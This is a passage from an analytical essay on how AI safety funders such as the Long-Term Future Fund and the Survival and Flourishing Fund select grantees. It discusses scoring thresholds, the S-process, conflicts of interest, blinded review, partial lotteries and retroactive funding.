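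There seems to be no evidence yet on whether public praise of this kind changes what jobs people choose. The people with the most talkative friends could also get the most nominations. CEA could instead ask organisations for specific examples, such as a payroll system that saved the staff 20 hours a month, and check them with the colleagues who benefited. Some of the most useful work would still have to stay private, because a manager who quietly settles a dispute can't publish the details without restarting it.

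## How grant-makers reward applicants, and proposals for change

A grant can pay for useful work that would go unnoticed on any forum, if a funder hears about the work and trusts the person proposing it. Grants also determine who can stay in AI safety without a job at an established organisation. A few funders control most of the money, so their habits strongly affect what applicants try to become known for.

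### Where the money comes from

Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors fund them in public, tracks the field's main funders. The figures below are estimates from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
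| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | about $32M | $93M |

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, even though it expects to give more than twice as much. Both shares are rough. Some money appears twice, for example when one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. But its public database leaves out some AI grants.

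Counting funders overstates how dispersed the money is. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies much of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round.

Jack Lewars, in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), proposes judging how concentrated funding is by whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, would find it hard to replace Coefficient. Its *Support us* page lists a Coefficient grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, about two-thirds of what SFF gave to everyone in 2025. The research organisation FAR.AI has more options. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, though one is Coefficient.

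Lewars has heard organisations ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, because he advises donors and runs a fund. But Coefficient has asked for the same thing in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

An unknown applicant can apply for only a small part of this money. The funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient also accepts applications for certain kinds of work, so the share open to applicants is higher than that. Most of the other large funders look for grantees themselves. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests.

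### How the Long-Term Future Fund chose

Until it closed in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the best-known place where newcomers could apply for a grant without an introduction. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of $34,600. Its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) explains how the fund scored applications.

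1. The fund assigned each application to one manager, called the principal investigator.
2. That manager read the application and might also interview the applicant, read their earlier work, contact their referees or ask an outside expert.
3. The manager gave it a score from −5 to +5.
4. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold.

The fund's threshold for an application's average score was 2.5 until July 2023. The fund raised it to 2.9 in August because it had less money, so an application that averaged 2.7 would have succeeded in July and failed a month later.

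*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, says that in practice it had become the default for only one manager to look closely at an application, with Bergal giving a second opinion. Managers had other jobs and generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund. The median reply took 29 days, but a few very slow replies raised the average to 54. Most rejected applicants got no explanation, because the fund gave feedback only when a manager wanted to give it.

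Linch Zhang, one of the managers, described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of an elite university who wants to do independent research. The applicant might have a fairly prominent mentor who likes the project, though the fund's managers don't. Zhang would think better of someone with more signs of dedication, a stronger record or exceptional talent. He would think worse of someone who had acted deceitfully or recklessly, or who was the subject of rumours not serious enough for a formal investigation. Considering rumours can help managers avoid funding someone dangerous, but applicants can't respond to rumours they haven't heard.

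Some LTFF managers plan to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same procedure as LTFF's, with a threshold of 2.5 to 3 and a later check by other reviewers.

### What a good reputation saves

Suppose a manager has 20 hours for ten applications. Five applicants have worked with people the manager trusts, so the manager can decide each of their cases in an hour, with a phone call and a quick read. The other five have no such contacts, and each takes five hours to assess properly. All ten would take 30 hours. A manager who starts with the quick cases will finish all five of them and three of the others. The last two applicants will be delayed or hastily rejected, even if the manager has no preference for well-connected people.

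More evaluators would help, but they are hard to find. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, asked why charities didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Julian Hazell, who had written about the shortage, answered that grant-makers needed to be relatively senior people who already worked on AI safety.

Caleb Parikh, who led LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grant-makers rarely understand an area deeply without years of experience in it, so they struggle to feel confident about promising ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". A grant-maker who can't judge an idea may judge its author's standing instead. LTFF relied on part-time managers who did AI safety work themselves, which gave it more expertise but less time per application.

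### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders how much good each additional dollar would do, and a computer simulation combines their answers rather than averaging scores. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes the method.

1. For each application, every recommender draws a curve of how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much the applicant already has. The curves usually slope down.
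2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, stating how much they value letting each one direct the next dollar.
4. The simulation hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whom the funders value most at that point, and then to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
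5. The funders look at the result and make the final decision.

In this example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, assess two applicants, an established lab and a newcomer. The funder has $200,000 and trusts both recommenders equally, so Ana and Ben take turns allocating $50,000 at a time. They value each additional $50,000 as follows.

| | Lab, 1st | Lab, 2nd | Lab, 3rd | Lab, 4th | Newcomer, 1st | Newcomer, 2nd |
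|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the lab. Ben would have done the same had he gone first, but the lab's next $50,000 is now worth 6 to him and the newcomer's first $50,000 is worth 7, so he funds the newcomer. Ana gives the lab another $50,000. A further $50,000 is now worth 4 to Ben if it goes to the lab and 5 if it goes to the newcomer, so he funds the newcomer again. Each applicant ends up with $100,000.

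If the funder had averaged the two recommenders' values, the lab's four portions would have scored 9.5, 7, 5 and 4, and the newcomer's first portion would have scored 3.5, so the lab would have received everything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants to avoid this. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that every recommender is excited about.

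Ben has a small incentive to mislead. If he went first and answered honestly, he would give his first $50,000 to the lab, which would end up with $150,000, an outcome he values at 26. If he pretended to care less about the lab and left Ana to fund it, the money would be split evenly, an outcome he values at 27. The real simulation uses smaller steps, so the order matters less, but recommenders can still gain by leaving popular applicants to others. Funders can discourage this by trusting such recommenders less.

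### What applicants learn to do

Under the S-process, an applicant gains more from one enthusiastic recommender than from several who mildly approve. This helps unusual projects, but it also rewards applicants for finding out what a particular recommender likes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who says he isn't an effective altruist, was a recommender in a 2021 grant round that distributed $9.6 million. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, he reports that most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with EA. He worried that the movement was becoming an "increasingly Goodharted and inherently political and insider-biased system". He thought people had to present everything they did as part of a story about impact for it to count. He particularly criticised applicants who wanted money to persuade others to donate later, and suspected them of seeking money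 and power.

Mowshowitz's account suggests that an applicant could do well with a familiar affiliation and a persuasive story. It doesn't show that these caused the grants, because EA organisations may have made most of the applications or the best ones. He also thought SFF had carried out its approach unusually well. He served again in 2024 and wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he no longer found good opportunities scarce.

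A recommender in the 2026 round was harsher about the process, complaining in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, so a familiar name or a good first sentence must help. The recommender read no application in full and said that recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

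SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and had divided the detailed work among themselves. It also defended the long application form, saying that a shorter one would attract more careless submissions. The form is therefore a costly signal of the kind Spence described, though a good founder with little spare time may find it harder to complete than a weak applicant does. One commenter, used to medical research applications of over 100 pages, found SFF's much easier.

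Recommenders can also set grant sizes by accident. One recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The complainant objected, and the recommender changed some of them. In the 2026 round as a whole, one track gave $31 million against an expected $2–4 million, a difference applicants could hardly have planned for.

Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommended grant to John Wentworth over statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The withdrawal shows applicants that even an announced grant can depend on what they say publicly, though it isn't evidence that funders punish their critics, as some critics fear.

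### Friends and colleagues

Most AI safety grant-makers know some of the people they fund. When LTFF closed, it planned to send most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of the S-process. Oliver Habryka, who started the platform, was also an LTFF manager. Lightcone waived its 5% fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved of the waiver but pointed out that favouritism was the greater danger, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. On a $2 million contribution, the fees would have been $100,000, while favouritism could affect how the other $1.9 million was allocated.

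Funders have shared staff as well. Bergal chaired LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 40% of the fund's money. An applicant rejected by one could therefore be judged by the same person at the other. The two organisations began to separate in 2023, and Bergal stepped down as chair. In a comment on Bergal's announcement, a former LTFF manager described becoming sceptical of an arrangement that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The former manager wanted the fund to hire full-time staff from a wider pool, even if those staff had less expertise.

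Grant-makers usually respond to conflicts of interest by disclosing them. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised it and lived with its leader, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to one researcher's sister. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* that the fund's managers recorded their votes in a shared spreadsheet and flagged possible conflicts there. Outsiders who know about a conflict can give the decision less weight, but they still don't know what a neutral evaluator would have decided.

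Coefficient has gone further on financial conflicts. In October 2026 it announced that by default it would donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would not profit from policies it funds. Conflicts that arise from friendships can't be removed this way.

SFF's new advisory panel shows how hard it is to find anyone independent. SFF invited nine organisations to comment on disputed grants, but they cannot approve or veto them. SFF has named four of the nine, including FAR.AI, which has received SFF money. Such organisations know the field well, but they may be commenting on their rivals or partners.

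The best defence of these arrangements is that the people who know an applicant's work often know the applicant too. If every manager with a connection stands aside, the least informed managers decide. Donors have a similar problem. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka says rich donors often entrust their giving to someone they already have a very strong relationship with, because they fear a stranger would take advantage of them.

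A funder could test whether its managers' connections with applicants lead to favouritism or better judgement. It would look at grants that only just passed the threshold and compare the later results of applicants a manager knew with those of strangers. If the acquaintances did worse, the managers had probably held them to a lower standard. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a comparison.

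### Near misses and written feedback

Being rejected for one grant can also reduce an applicant's later funding. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt used review scores from a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. Applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff went on to receive more than twice as much funding as those just below it, a gap of about €180,000 over eight years. This was partly because the rejected applicants applied for grants less often.

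Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners received the extra money because they had achieved more with the first grant. Later funders apparently treated the grant itself as a sign of quality.

The label and the discouragement probably both matter in AI safety. An applicant to SFF's main rounds can guarantee eligibility by first winning a Speculation Grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 people with their own budgets. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so a Speculation Grant is nearly a requirement for later approval. Rejected Dutch scientists could often stay in a university job, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns that applicants who can't get money in time may take a safer job or start a PhD.

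Written feedback could keep good applicants from giving up. If LTFF had spent 20 minutes explaining each of its 615 rejections in the year to March 2023, it would have needed 205 hours, or five hours a week from one manager for 41 weeks. It would take much less time to tell only the near misses why they were rejected and whether to apply again.

Published reasons can also expose a funder's mistakes. Mowshowitz publicly criticized how ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war. He said that each year without a war should lower the estimate. Because he had published this reason, ALLFED was able to reply that the study it relied on already accounted for the peaceful years, so lowering the estimate again would count them twice.

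But applicants also learn from feedback what to say. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published invented examples, mainly for donors, of grants it would make at different budgets, and asked applicants not to tailor their proposals to the best examples. A funder can limit such tailoring by commenting on the project's particular weaknesses instead of describing an ideal applicant.

### Hiding names at the first stage

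*Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, 2017) measured how much authors' names affect reviewers. A computer science conference with 500 submissions assigned each paper four reviewers, only two of whom could see who had written it. Seeing who had written a paper multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for those at top universities and 2.10 for those at top companies.

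If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 20% chance of recommending a paper, multiplying the odds by 1.63 raises the chance to 29%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to 34%. These figures call for some caution, because Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) that the statistical test could sometimes detect bias where there was none. The experiment also doesn't show which reviewers were right, because a good record can be real evidence about a paper.

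An AI safety funder could ask each applicant for a one-page anonymous summary and fully review the highest-scoring fifth. Applicants would have less reason to collect famous referees and more reason to explain their idea well, but also more reason to polish the page with AI. Anonymising summaries wouldn't work perfectly in a field where evaluators recognise one another's projects, but they are least likely to recognise those of newcomers, who have the most to gain.

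It suits research proposals better than career-change grants. The Long-Term Future Fund said the quality of applicants and their fit with the project significantly influenced its decisions, and a request for four months' living costs gives reviewers little else to judge.

### Partial lotteries

Reviewers often disagree about which good proposal is best. For *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 American medical research proposals and found no agreement about their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if some had been poor. One response is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove weak proposals, may fund outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest.

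The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used lotteries for one type of grant since 2013, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began trying one in 2017. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (2020). They invited 325 applicants, and 126 replied. Of those, 63% accepted the lottery for that scheme and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Applicants who had won funding viewed lotteries more favourably than those who had not.

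Most respondents also said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. This counts against the hope that lotteries stop people from wasting time on small improvements. The survey measures opinions, so it can't show whether the lottery funded better research.

In a recent AI safety round, the platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received funding. A similar round could fund the ten best endorsed projects outright and choose the other 23 by lottery from the remaining 81, giving each a 28% chance. An endorsed applicant outside the top ten would no longer lose because an evaluator hadn't heard of them, and nobody could treat a lottery win as proof of superior ability.

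The 58 applicants who lost the draw would also make a fair comparison group, so the funder could find out what its grants achieve. A lottery would give people more reason to submit several acceptable proposals than to perfect one, but limiting each person to one entry would help prevent this. Reviewers would also have to remove dangerous projects before the draw. No AI safety funder appears to have tried a partial lottery.

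### Grants that allow time to fail

Short grants favour work that quickly produces something to show, as Wentworth's selection model predicts. If each funding round in the earlier example lasts six months, the researcher on the easy problem is eight times as likely to have a result after one round (80% against 10%), but only about three times as likely after two years (almost 100% against 34%).

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute gives five-year terms and tolerates early failure. Its scientists published nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1%, but they also produced more flops. They had other advantages, such as generous budgets and prestige, so the length of the grants may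 explain only part of the difference.

In AI safety, long grants go mainly to organisations. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and Redwood Research more than $70 million over two. Individuals in LTFF's examples typically get funding for four months to a year, although an unknown researcher working on a hard problem may need more time than an established organisation does.

Longer grants give people less reason to choose easy projects, but also less reason to admit that a project has failed. They also reduce the number of people a fund can support. At $100,000 a year each, $1 million pays for ten people for one year or five for two. A funder could start with a one-year grant and extend it if the researcher has learned something, even if only why the approach won't work. LTFF was willing to consider such cases, at least in principle. One of its hypothetical grants was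 for somebody who had produced no substantial results with an earlier grant and wanted to switch subjects, but the fund would make it only with an unusually large budget.

### Many small decision-makers

A regranting programme gives several people their own budgets and lets each make grants without a committee. If one regrantor dislikes an applicant, the applicant can try another, so their career doesn't depend on one person's opinion.

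The largest trial of regranting ended before anyone could judge its results. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees lost money they had expected or worried that they would have to return money they had received. The collapse shows that having many decision-makers offers little security if they all depend on one donor, but it is not evidence of how well the regrantors chose.

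Manifund has run regranting since 2023. It distributed $6 million through 144 grants in 2025 and can make a grant within days. The method is fast, but these figures don't measure whether it picks better projects. Regrantors may rely on friends even more than a fund does, because people they know bring them ideas. Manifund reduces this problem by letting strangers submit proposals, which it publishes.

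Having more decision-makers also raises the chance that one of them will fund a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that funders judge independently, and that each has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one and a 50% chance of recognising a particular good one.

| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
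| One funder decides | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of five can fund it | 41% | 97% |
| Two of five must agree | 8% | 81% |

Requiring two of five funders to agree is better on both counts than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the five are friends who make the same mistakes. Lewars thinks a few large funders who share their views with each other would be safer than one dominant funder, but sharing views too early can make their opinions less independent. They could record their own judgements before discussing them.

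Requiring two signatures would slow down small, harmless grants unnecessarily. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, after a 15-minute application. A mistake at that size costs little, so an evaluator can take a chance on somebody without references. Larger grants, and those for potentially dangerous work, could require a second funder.

### Paying after the results are known

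Retroactive funding pays for a project once people can judge its results. Someone with an unfashionable idea wouldn't need to impress a funder in advance, and doing useful work would matter more than writing a good proposal. An investor can cover the project's costs in the meantime by buying a share in it, often called an impact certificate, and sell the share to a funder if the project succeeds.

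Retroactive payments must be larger than advance grants because failed projects receive nothing. *The Long Term Future Fund*, an archive of passages from Alexander's newsletter, describes a plan to base awards on what a funder would have paid in advance, adjusted for the chance of success. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a project with a 50% chance of success, it should pay $40,000 if the project succeeds, which keeps its average cost at $20,000.

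Paying for success works if failure merely wastes money, but it can be dangerous if failure hurts other people. Suppose a retroactive funder pays 30 cents for every dollar of benefit and nothing for failures, and an investor can put $50,000 into one of two projects.

| | Safe project | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | Certain benefit of $200,000 | 30% chance of a $1 million benefit, 70% chance of $1 million in harm |
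| Average payment to the investor | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Investor's average profit | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Average value to the world, after costs | $150,000 | −$450,000 |

The investor prefers the gamble because the funder pays for the benefit while other people bear the harm. In AI safety, the gamble might be publishing research that could either improve defences or help attackers. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this objection in *Impact Markets May Incentivize Predictably Net-Negative Projects* (2022).

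A funder can refuse to reward a success that looked harmful at the outset. On average the gamble above does $400,000 of harm before costs, so the funder would pay nothing even if it succeeded. But the funder must then estimate what a sensible person would have expected beforehand, which is the kind of judgement retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Investors must also believe that the funder will stick to the rule.

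They must also believe that the funder will still exist. *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, from the same archive, records a plan to offer shares in projects that Alexander's own grants programme had turned down. The plan had five potential buyers for the successful projects, including LTFF, which has since closed. Applicants who can't find an investor must pay their own costs until the award, so people without savings are again at a disadvantage. Investors, like grant-makers, may prefer people they know.

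The trials so far have been small. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects in 2015, but this didn't create a lasting market. In 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. It also gave $132,000 in upfront grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. Using both methods makes sense because prizes can reward unknown researchers and grants let people without money start work.

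The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) adjusts the budgets of the people who make Speculation Grants through settlements it calls "impact futures". If the settlements depend on what later evaluators think of a grant, they reward people for spotting good projects early, but also for guessing what those evaluators will like. A funder could weaken the second incentive by waiting until a project has results and asking people outside its usual circle to judge them.
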